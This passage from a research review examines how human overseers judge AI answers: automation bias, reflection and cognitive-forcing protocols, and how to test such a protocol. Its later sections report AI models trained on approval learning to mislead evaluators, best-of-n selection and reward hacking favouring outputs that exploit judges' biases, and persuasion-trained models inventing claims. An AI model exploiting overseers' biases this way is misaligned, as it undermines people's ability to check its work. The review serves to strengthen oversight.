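If the features are independent, there is a 46% chance that he is a Conda, 31% a Dengo, 15% a Bango and 8% an Acanda. An analyst who weighed the 12 features perfectly but ignored the base rates (the sizes of the tribes) would have narrowly preferred Acanda, which makes up only 5% of the population.

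| Number of analysts who | ACH (of 25) | No set method (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 | 17 |
| Considered which evidence distinguished the tribes | 20 | 8 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 | 1 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 | 13 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 | 8 |

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) made analysts more thorough in several ways but hardly changed how many found the right answer. It may have drawn their attention away from the base rates, since far fewer analysts using ACH considered the sizes of the tribes. Twenty analysts using ACH rated at least two tribes as equally likely, compared with 3 of the 16 analysts not using it who ranked all four.

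The analysts didn't follow the method fully either. Only five of the 25 counted just the evidence against each tribe, while 19 counted evidence on both sides. Nine reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own table. Dhami and colleagues point out that counting both sides is the better strategy because it uses all the information. An official British manual also departs from ACH by having analysts score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores.

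The analysts were also less biased than the designers of ACH had assumed. All those without a set method considered all four tribes, and most used evidence both for and against. Dhami and colleagues describe an older experiment with 24 people in which ACH reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among those with experience, partly because the experienced group was less biased to begin with.

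With 25 people in each group, the test was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The 95% confidence interval for ACH's effect on choosing the right tribe runs from about 24 percentage points worse to 29 better. The task was also well suited to calculation, and a supporter of ACH could argue that its table is most useful when analysts have hundreds of reports and no probabilities. Dhami and colleagues expect it to do worse on such problems, but they didn't test that.

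An organisation that adopts a procedure like this should therefore check whether the answers are accurate as well as whether staff completed the steps. The ACH group would have looked considerably better if judged only on completing the steps.

### Prompts and rules in legal and other decisions

*Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements* (2025) reviews 38 studies to find methods that courts and forensic experts could use. It covers bias by race, gender, age and similar characteristics, but not anchoring or confirmation bias. Most of the studies tested hiring decisions, and only about one in eight concerned criminal justice. They are still useful for comparing prompts with changes to the decision itself.

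Bias fell clearly across the whole group in 14 of the 18 studies that changed the procedure or the information people saw, but in only 7 of the 18 that tried to change the decision-maker. It fell clearly in 3 of the 9 studies that asked people to pause, reflect or correct themselves.

The comparison probably overstates how well the changes to procedure work. Seven of the 14 successes come from a single article about how to arrange job candidates on a list, so the 14 are not independent. Some of the methods also change the outcome without improving judgment. For instance, displaying candidates in groups can lead people to choose more evenly from each group, which is fairer only if the candidates are equally good.

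Prompts worked better when they told people what to focus on. An on-screen reminder warned that age can bias hiring and directed attention to skills relevant to the job. It narrowed the gap in ratings between younger and older applicants. A "pause and plan" step made teachers less likely to refer Black pupils for discipline. Instructions about bias led mock jurors to discuss it more but did not reduce the differences in verdicts, and the jurors sometimes overcorrected.

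Some of the procedural changes also require thought, but at an earlier stage. In one hiring study, people decided how much weight to give each criterion before they saw any applications, and this removed male raters' preference for one gender. Teachers who marked work against a detailed list of criteria no longer gave different grades according to race. Before she reads the AI's explanation, the engineer could similarly write down which tests a fix must pass. This would make it harder for her to lower the standard for an explanation she liked.

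Only two of the 38 studies found strong effects on professionals' decisions in real work. In one, a standard protocol for managing labour reduced caesareans among Black patients and improved their babies' health, without harming other patients. The protocol took no extra time with each patient. In the other, police officers spent about 12 hours learning about bias and practising in simulators with immediate feedback, which required instructors and special equipment. Complaints of discrimination fell over the ten months the researchers monitored.

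## Results with people who judge AI answers

An overseer usually starts reflecting after she has seen the AI's answer, and she often knows that the AI is right most of the time. This makes her task harder than that of the car mechanics, who heard a price from a stranger and knew more about cars than he did. In most experiments with AI answers, people who reflected or did research still accepted many of the AI's mistakes. The few methods that led people to accept fewer mistakes sometimes also made them doubt correct answers.

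### Deference and confirmation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Deferring to a machine is often sensible. If an AI answers 75 of 100 questions correctly and a reviewer alone would answer 55 correctly, copying the AI raises her score to 75. But she then catches none of the AI's 25 mistakes, which she was hired to find.

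People tend to accept AI systems' mistakes. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing an AI's predictions raised people's accuracy from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%. They agreed with correct predictions much more often than they corrected wrong ones, and adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

Once an overseer thinks the AI is probably right, its answer becomes her own belief, and she starts to favor evidence that confirms it. Suppose the AI supports a fix with five claims, and the engineer reviewing it checks four and finds them true. The mistake is in the fifth, but she is now more confident in the fix and harder to persuade that it is wrong than if she had checked nothing.

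An AI can also strengthen a mistake that people made themselves. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes teams that answered questions with help from AI systems. The teams missed only 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct AI advice, but they missed 64.5% when one AI agreed with their wrong answer.

### Two arguments before a conversation

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would defer less to an AI if they first saw arguments for both possible answers. They gave 192 people four hard two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People could discuss each question with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chatbot. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly, but participants knew only that it was right most of the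 time.

Everyone first gave a probability for each answer without help, and these initial judgments were right 55% of the time. Half of them then read the model's arguments for both answers. Everyone questioned the model, spending about seven minutes on each question, and then gave a final probability.

The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's answer in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

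Here p is the probability and ln is the natural logarithm. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 75% has 1.1, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. The step from 90% to 99% is large on this scale because the remaining doubt shrinks from one in ten to one in a hundred.

| | No arguments | Arguments for both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the model's answer | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
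| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

A movement of 1.60 would take someone from 50% to 83%, and a movement of 1.07 would take them from 50% to 74%. The arguments therefore made people noticeably less deferential, but did not significantly improve accuracy. Neither group did better than the model alone, which was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus if their way of questioning the model proved useful, but this made no significant difference either.

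When the model was wrong, people who had read the arguments were more accurate than those who had not. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so the finding is exploratory and needs repeating. People gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where the model was wrong. They were right 71% of the time overall, so they must have been right about 82% of the time when the model was right. If the arguments made no difference when the model was right, a rough estimate is that they raised accuracy when it was wrong from 30% to 45%.

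Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which people overcame a wrong answer. In 20 of them, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, people had caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. The other 12 included slips and lucky guesses. Catching contradictions helps with a model like GPT-3.5, but it won't expose a model that is consistently wrong.

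### Checking the Brier score

Surprisingly, the group with the worse Brier score was, if anything, more accurate. In the forecasting tournaments, the Brier score was the sum of the squared errors for every possible outcome. When there are two possible answers, some researchers count the squared error for only one, which halves the score. Recchia and colleagues do not give their formula.

The reported scores seem to count both answers. If they counted only one, someone who was right 73% of the time and completely certain every time would score 0.27. To score 0.376 with that accuracy, people would have had to be almost certain of their wrong answers and only about 60% sure of their right ones, which is hard to believe. If both answers are counted, someone who always gave the model's answer a 75% probability would score 0.375, almost the same as the people who read the arguments.

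The arguments worsened the score under both versions of the formula. Recchia and colleagues explain that the group without arguments trusted the model more, and the model was usually right. If someone gives a right answer 75% probability instead of 90%, her score on that question worsens from 0.02 to 0.125, although she still counts as correct.

### Twenty minutes of research

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to the internet. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. For each question, the freelancers gave a first probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second. They then researched online for about 20 minutes without AI and gave a third. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, but the freelancers again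 knew only that it was right most of the time.

Researching a question made people more confident in the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong. Research still helped on average, because the AI was usually right. Among people who had no other help, it multiplied the odds they gave to the correct answer by 2.17, which would raise a probability of 75% to 87%. But their final accuracy was 74%, no higher than if they had copied the AI's answers, even though they spent 20 minutes on each question.

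The researchers think people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, as the engineer did for the four true claims. They saw the same rise in confidence in a second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer. Another possible cause is that websites may also be misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare people who research the same questions with and without seeing the AI's answer.

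Ten people did research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 among those who saw only GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten did better than all 106 people in the main study, and two did worse than almost all of them. Seeing the AI's answers may have pulled both weak and strong researchers towards the AI's level, but ten people are too few to be sure.

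About half of the 106 participants also received six questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The questions didn't help either. Accuracy was 73% with them and 74% without, and in the first wave the group with the questions did significantly worse. People with the questions moved as far towards the AI's wrong answers as people without them, but less far towards its right answers. Experts who reviewed the questions for the wrong answers thought that only about 40% of those questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

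Both models were about two years old when the paper appeared in 2025, and they are much weaker than current ones. A newer model would probably get more of these questions right and contradict itself less. Reviewers would then have fewer mistakes to catch, but each mistake would come with fewer clues.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful experiment from 2022, by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. Perhaps they answered from their own knowledge when they could and copied the chatbot when they couldn't, which works only while people know things that the chatbot doesn't. The difference could also arise because people send more messages about hard questions.

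### Reading an argument and thinking of one

Recchia and colleagues based their use of opposing arguments on experiments by Lord and colleagues, but Lord's participants had to imagine the opposite result themselves. Reading someone else's argument is a different task, with different strengths and weaknesses.

The main advantage of a written argument is that it can supply knowledge. Someone who has never studied Lojban can't think of a reason why a sentence in it might be ungrammatical, however hard she tries, but a written argument could point to the rule. It also spares her the struggle to find objections herself. In the hindsight experiments, that struggle may have convinced the students that there were no objections to find.

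The main disadvantage is that she now has to judge whether the argument is good. She knows roughly how much she trusts an objection that comes from her own experience, but a chatbot can write fluently in favour of either answer. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetorical tricks in AI debates won people over to whichever side used them. If the model that gave a wrong answer also writes the case against that answer, the case may omit the decisive fact because the model lacks that information.

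Two arguments of similar length can also make a question look more evenly balanced than it is. This could explain why people in the first study moved less towards the model's answer. They may also have learned that the model can make a good case for anything, and so given less weight to its explanations. Psychologists usually use "considering the opposite" to mean that people think of objections themselves. Either effect could occur without that, so the study does not show whether the technique works on AI answers.

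Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that people can also ignore an alternative they are shown. They selected the questions on which a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident, and showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points when the AI's own answer was right and 5.3 points, which was not significant, when it was wrong. People anchored on the answer listed first and tended to discount the other even when it was correct.

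### What doubt costs when the AI is usually right

A method that makes people more doubtful of every answer will help with the wrong ones and hurt with the right ones. Its overall effect depends on how common each kind is:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × gain − a × loss

Here *a* is the share of the AI's answers that are right. The gain is how much people's accuracy rises when the AI is wrong, and the loss is how much their accuracy falls when the AI is right.

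If an AI is right 75% of the time, as in both studies by Recchia and colleagues, a 5-point drop in a judge's accuracy on right answers cancels a 15-point gain on wrong ones. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a 1-point drop cancels a 19-point gain. Suppose the engineer reviews 1,000 fixes, of which 950 are sound. A new form leads her to catch 10 more of the 50 faulty ones, a gain of 20 points. But she also rejects 19 more of the sound ones, a loss of 2 points, so she makes nine more mistakes overall.

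She may still be right to use the form, because letting through a fault that charges customers twice is worse than delaying a sound fix. In this example, the form is worth using if a missed fault is more than about twice as bad as a wrong rejection. But as the AI improves, the same amount of extra doubt will lead her to reject more sound fixes and catch fewer faults.

The gain is also limited because overseers can correct a mistake only if they can find the right answer. Xu and colleagues gave 1,586 questions to GPT-5-mini and had several people answer each one without help. The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite, teams of people and AI systems did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

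A useful method therefore has to make people doubt the AI's wrong answers more than its right ones. Higher accuracy alone does not show this, since people can become more accurate by copying a good AI more often. An increase in rejected wrong answers does not show it either, since people might have rejected more right answers too.

### Making people think before they accept

Designers first tried to reduce deference by having the AI explain its answers. But explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong answers, and research cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026) found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

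In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos adapted cognitive forcing strategies from medicine to computer interfaces. Their designs made people think before using the AI's advice, for example by having them decide first, delaying the advice or making them ask for it. People relied less on wrong advice with these designs than with ordinary explanations. However, they tended to find the most effective designs the most frustrating, which is a problem if staff are to use them every day.

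Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard.

Committing to an answer first gives an overseer a record of her own view before the AI can influence it, but she may still abandon that view when she should keep it. In both studies by Recchia and colleagues, everyone gave a probability before seeing the AI's answer, and they still moved towards its mistakes. They might have moved further without this step, but neither study had a group that skipped it. Committing may also be risky, because someone who has written down a wrong answer can become attached to it, especially if an AI then agrees with her.

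Another way to make people think is to have them justify their decisions. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested this on 129 students in a data science course. Each student wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight changes, four of them flawed by design. One cited an invented theory, another recommended irrelevant data, a third misread what a result would mean, and the last moved the main hypothesis to the wrong place. All the students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, but half also had to write down why.

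| | No justification | Written justification |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |

When students had to write justifications, they accepted far fewer flawed suggestions and no fewer sound ones, as an employer would want. They made the right decision about 58% of the time without justifications and 73% with them. Many of the justifications were superficial, so having to write something may have helped even when the result was poor. Students who lacked the relevant knowledge still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions.

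The benefit would be smaller with a better AI. If only 5% of suggestions were flawed, a 24-point gain in accuracy on those would raise overall accuracy by 1.2 points. A loss of about 1.3 points on the sound suggestions would cancel that gain. With around 65 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a loss that small.

The choice of question may matter too. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. Some first had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task feel more demanding. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. People thought the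 "what if" question was more helpful, however, so choosing between the two questions by asking users would probably have favored the less effective one.

For the engineer, a question about assumptions might be "What does this fix assume about refunds?" It resembles the two-reasons rule, but it points her to a specific part of the AI's reasoning and doesn't tell her which verdict to reach. It could therefore be less likely to cause general doubt, although this experiment can't confirm that without separate results for good and bad plans.

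### Showing evidence or a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran the most detailed comparison of what to show an overseer. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, had people judge whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. A second AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Different groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of its work. The table gives their accuracy on 280 sentences for which the checking AI was unsure of its verdict:

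| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Two AI cases for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

The full output helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Search results and quotations alone were the only form of help that improved accuracy in one case without reducing it in the other. With only this evidence, people had to reach their own verdict, and a quotation can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it.

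Two opposing cases made no difference, and people may have ignored them. This doesn't quite match the finding by Recchia and colleagues that opposing arguments helped when the model was wrong. But participants in the Recchia study could question the model afterwards, whereas Jain and colleagues' participants could search the web even without help, so they had less need of arguments.

People can also get help from an AI critic, which looks for flaws in another AI's work. Jain and colleagues describe OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, which found flaws better than individual people did. But teams of people and CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote questions about its own answers. These were also a kind of criticism, and they were no more successful.

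The right kind of help can change as people gain experience. After the raters had practised, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations then no longer helped them, and showing them the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than no help. A company that tested a form only on new staff could miss such a change.

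Human review may work better for some tasks than for others. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment in which reviewers checked cases against a set of legal requirements with an AI's help. In these cases, a court can rule for one side because the other hasn't responded. The reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its wrong advice. Mistakes are probably easier to find when reviewers check one stated requirement at a time than when they judge a whole answer.

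### Choosing which answers people review

Overseers can also avoid much of the harm of doubt by reviewing only the answers most likely to be wrong. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when it was confident and sent the other 280 of their 1,918 sentences to people. The AI was right on 87.7% of all the sentences but on only 60.5% of those 280, so people who doubted it there were less likely to be rejecting a right answer. Several people judged each of the 280 sentences with the help of search results and quotations, and using their majority verdicts raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

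This approach relies on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues tried it on a wider range of tasks and improved accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. On tasks that involved detecting deception, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

In another test, the AI split each question into smaller ones and passed those it was unsure of to people. This helped with reading long texts and looking up facts, but not with detecting deception. The smaller questions covered the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether anyone in it was behaving suspiciously, so people never assessed that.

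## Specifying and testing a reflection protocol for an overseer

An instruction to "think about why the AI might be wrong" leaves a lot unspecified. One reviewer could follow it by typing half a sentence before approving, and another by spending an afternoon on a trivial fix. A protocol has to specify which judgments it applies to, whether the overseer answers before seeing the AI's answer, how many reasons she must give, who supplies them, how she combines her second judgment with her first, and when she stops.

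### A sample protocol

The engineer's company could print these steps on its approval form. The thresholds are only illustrations.

1. Use this form for any fix that changes how money moves, and for any other fix the AI marks as uncertain.
2. Before opening the AI's explanation, read the changed code and look up how many similar fixes caused a fault. Write down the probability that this one will.
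3. Read the explanation. Now suppose the fix has caused a fault, and write down two ways it could have happened. At least one should involve something the fix assumes. If you can't think of two, write "none found" and go on. If you don't know this part of the software, ask someone who does.
4. Write down a second probability and average it with the first.
5. Run a test for each objection. If the fix fails one, reject it.
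6. If it passes, approve it when the average is below 5%. Otherwise, pass it to a colleague without revealing your numbers.
7. Stop after 20 minutes. If you are still undecided, pass the fix on.

The evidence is best for the number of reasons requested and for averaging estimates. Among British public employees, giving two reasons reduced anchoring by a third to a half, while asking for ten increased hindsight bias in small experiments. The "none found" option should keep the engineer from taking difficulty filling in the form as a sign that the fix is safe, but nobody has tested it. Averaging two estimates by the same person usually makes them a little more accurate, and it limits the loss of accuracy when the second is worse. But most of those experiments used quantities such as historical dates, not the risk of a software fault.

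The case for answering first is weaker. In both studies by Recchia and colleagues, everyone answered first and still moved towards the AI's mistakes. Step 2 at least gives the engineer one number that the explanation can't have influenced, and shows her the record of similar fixes before she has a view to defend. In step 3 she gives her own objections because AI-written objections have had mixed results.

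The trigger and the time limit are based mostly on reasoning. Jain and colleagues improved accuracy by sending people only the answers the AI was unsure of, but Xu and colleagues found almost no gain from this on a wider range of tasks. Twenty minutes of research made people more confident in an AI's wrong answers, so a longer time limit would not necessarily be safer.

### When the gains outweigh the harm

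Soll and colleagues warn that listing reasons against a judgment may help the many people who are overconfident but make the few who are underconfident worse. The same is true of one person's judgments. Suppose that a share *b* of an overseer's judgments are biased in the direction the protocol corrects. The protocol improves each of these by *g* and worsens each of the others by *h*. It helps overall when:

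b × g > (1 − b) × h

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of the engineer's 100 risk estimates are too low because she trusts fluent explanations. The protocol moves each of these 12 percentage points closer to the truth and each of the other 70 estimates 4 points further away. The gain is 360 points and the loss is 280, so her average error falls by 0.8 points. If only 20 estimates were biased, the gain would be 240 points and the loss 320, so her average error would rise by 0.8 points. If g is the gain per biased estimate and h is the loss per unbiased one, the protocol breaks even when the biased share is h ÷ (g + h), which is 25% here.

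The protocol also takes time on every judgment, biased or not. If the company values that time as much as a one-point improvement in each estimate, the 0.8-point improvement does not justify using the protocol.

A good trigger can turn the protocol's net loss into a net gain. Suppose only 10% of the engineer's estimates are biased, but 40% of those on payment fixes are. With the same *g* and *h*, using the protocol on every estimate would gain 120 points and lose 360 per hundred estimates. Using it only on payment fixes would gain 480 points and lose 240 per hundred payment-fix estimates.

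A single verdict is not enough to measure *b*. *b* also differs from the share of fixes that are faulty, because the engineer can trust an explanation too much and still be right to approve the fix. To measure it, the company would have to take many judgments made with and without the protocol and compare them with known answers.

### Picking the best of a hundred

This condition applies when the overseer judges outputs as they come. But developers often have a model produce many outputs and keep the one a judge rates highest, a method called best-of-n selection. Christiano's approval-directed agent would choose its actions in a similar way. This kind of selection finds the outputs the judge most overrates as well as the good ones.

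Suppose that a share *p* of outputs happen to exploit a bias, for example by sounding unusually sure, and that any such output beats all the honest ones. The chance that the winner among *n* outputs is exploitative is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Outputs to choose from | 1% exploit the bias | A protocol cuts this by two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 3% |
| 100 | 63% | 28% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 96% |

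The protocol removes two thirds of the problem for someone who judges one output at a time, but almost none of it when there are 1,000 candidates. Cutting the share by two thirds has about the same effect as cutting the number of candidates by two thirds, so a developer who generates 300 outputs instead of 100 brings the figure back to 63%.

The calculation assumes that outputs are independent, that an exploitative output always wins, and that the protocol makes two thirds of exploitative outputs harmless while leaving the rest as effective as before. The last assumption doesn't match the experiments very well. When car experts argued against a customer's price, the *size* of the anchoring effect fell by two thirds. If the protocol similarly shrinks an unearned advantage from 10 points to 3, that advantage can still decide between two outputs of nearly equal quality, but it will no longer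 lift a bad output above a much better one. The protocol then protects better than the table suggests.

Biases may also be harder to exploit than the table suggests. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model against AI judges with known flaws. For each flaw, they multiplied how often the model stumbled on it by how often the judge fell for it. The model nearly always learned to exploit the flaw with the highest product first, and it did not learn to exploit flaws that it rarely stumbled on. A protocol that makes an overseer fall for a trick less often could therefore prevent a model from learning that trick in training, or at least delay it. However, the model exploited flaws only on hard problems, where it seldom earned a reward honestly, and overseers are also likely to need the most help on such problems.

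Experiments on selecting the best of several candidates have had mixed results. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a model repeatedly picked the most promising of several next steps for an AI agent. Only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts involved cheating, and selection did not make cheating more common. But *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, reports that with more candidates, selection increasingly favoured those whose scores were too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines the danger, which is that beyond some number of candidates, true quality falls while the judged score keeps rising. The judges in these experiments were models, and nobody has found that number for a person following a protocol.

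### Training on approval and convincing errors

The best-known evidence on human judges comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve of. After this training, evaluators approved more of the model's answers, including more of the wrong ones, but the answers were not correct more often.

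*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious faults in that experiment. In one of its two tasks, the model answered questions about a story, but the training code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained the answer. The program that scored the answers was not given the story, so it could reward only what sounded plausible. When Chandna and colleagues corrected this and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one version of this task, without human evaluators, and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

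Persuasive errors succeeded when the judge could not check the answer, but honest answers did better once the judge had the story. An overseer who sees only an AI's explanation is in the same position as the judge without the story, however carefully she reflects on it.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested selection on real people, though they chose replies for persuasion rather than approval. British adults discussed political issues with AI models. In one experiment, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and the person saw only that one. With openly available models, this increased the shift in people's opinions by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The gain in persuasion was much smaller with leading commercial models,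 perhaps because their replies varied less.

The false claims may not be why people were persuaded, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. Replies persuaded people mainly by including more claims, and the errors seem to have been a by-product. This suggests that a long explanation full of checkable details deserves no extra trust until the engineer has checked some of them.

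*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to argue for conviction in historical trials at London's Old Bailey, and rewarded them almost entirely for shifting a juror's belief. With a sceptical juror, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Honest tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from invented claims. The juror was another AI, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the invented claims a person would have believed.

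### A test before use

A test of the protocol needs cases with known answers, such as old fixes whose results the company now knows. It also needs both sound and faulty fixes, because a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score on faulty fixes alone.

In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors among an AI's assessments of teaching videos and had experts review the assessments. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. They often recognised an error without changing their own ratings, so a test should score the reviewer's final decision as well as whether they noticed a problem.

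Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used an even mix. People who had finished high school judged eight of an AI's answers to difficult science and maths problems, four right and four wrong. Different groups saw different material with the answers. The table gives the share of answers they accepted, worked out from the reported accuracy figures:

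| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Arguments for and against were the only material that both raised acceptance of right answers and clearly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. This is encouraging for protocols in which an AI supplies the objections, but with 25 people in each group, the fall from 53% to 47% could easily be due to chance.

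The harm a protocol does is especially hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accepted faulty fixes from 40% to 30%, a test needs roughly 350 judgments of faulty fixes in each group. To detect a rise in rejected sound fixes from 5% to 7%, it needs about 2,200 judgments of sound fixes in each group, and more if each reviewer judges many. Since most fixes are sound, that rise could cancel the benefit. Researchers running a small trial could therefore detect the benefit, miss the harm and recommend a protocol that makes decisions worse.

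The comparison group should spend as long on each fix as the group with the protocol, but use the time however it likes. Otherwise the company may credit the protocol with an improvement that came from 20 minutes of extra attention. The company should also compare both groups with a rule of always accepting the AI's answer, which people in several experiments failed to beat.

Some test cases should come from subjects the reviewers have not practised on, since a habit learned on payment fixes may not carry over to other subjects. The company should test the same people again after a few months of daily use, because by then they may be pasting in the same two objections each time.

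Reviewers who know that half the fixes are faulty will be more suspicious than they are at work. The company could use an even mix to compare versions of the protocol, then slip an occasional faulty fix into ordinary work, with a safeguard to stop it going live. That would also show whether reviewers use the protocol properly when they don't know it's a test.

### Finding and training better judges

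In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed research of this kind early on. They were interested in debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which was more truthful and useful. Whether this rewards honesty depends on the judge. They suspected that debate might correct the mistakes of judges above some threshold of ability and amplify the biases of those below it, but they didn't know which side most people fall on.

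AI systems in 2019 could not debate well in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell suggested using people instead. Two experts, one of them lying, would debate a question in their field before a judge who didn't know the subject. In one informal trial, the judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest expert never noticed the mistake. In the next, the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge of the debate identified the honest expert. Later judges saw only the transcript. They read the two answers first, had to report how confident they had been before reading the debate, and were to spend no more than 15 to 20 minutes.

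Irving and Askell hoped to find, train or assemble "superjudges", much as the forecasting tournaments had identified unusually accurate forecasters. They asked how to tell good judges from bad ones, whether good judgment in one subject carries over to others, whether practice or debiasing helps, and whether teams do better. One way to identify good judges would be to compare their verdicts with those of people who had more time. Another option, besides finding better judges, was to learn which questions people judge badly and stop AI systems from pretending to answer them.

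They also insisted that the debaters be good at lying, because judges who beat a clumsy liar may still lose to a skilled one. For the same reason, after a first round of its test, the company could collect the faulty fixes that got past reviewers using the protocol, have an AI produce many more like them, and try those on new reviewers. A protocol that works only on accidental mistakes would fail this second round.

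Much of the research since then has tested ways of arranging the debate. Recchia and colleagues describe experiments that compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert or AI argues for one answer, which is right only half the time. In one experiment, judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and so were less accurate. Another study replaced the human judges with weaker AI models. These experiments address part of the 2019 programme, but Recchia and colleagues found little empirical work on judges' biases in this setting.

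### Changing the task or adding judges

Reflection may be the wrong place to start. Soll and colleagues suggest changing people's surroundings when they are too tired or distracted to apply a thinking strategy, and using checklists or fixed rules for recurring decisions. The company could run an automatic refund test on every payment fix, which would take none of the engineer's attention and work equally well when the engineer is tired.

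Another option is to change how fixes are selected. If 1% of outputs exploit the engineer's bias, having her choose among 3 candidates instead of 100 cuts the chance of an exploitative winner from 63% to 3%, a much larger reduction than the protocol achieved. However, the best of 3 honest fixes will usually be worse than the best of 100. One compromise is to have automatic tests narrow the 100 candidates to a few before she chooses. Another is to pick at random among several high-scoring candidates, favoring those with higher scores. In the robot experiments, one version of this reduced safety violations only from 9.8% to 8.2%.

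Adding judges helps if their mistakes differ. Suppose an output must fool two judges to win, and each is fooled by 1% of outputs. If their errors are independent, only one output in 10,000 fools both, and the highest-scoring of 100 outputs will fool both about 1% of the time. If the same outputs fool both, the second judge adds nothing. AI judges seem to be somewhere in between. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, combining several judges reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it.

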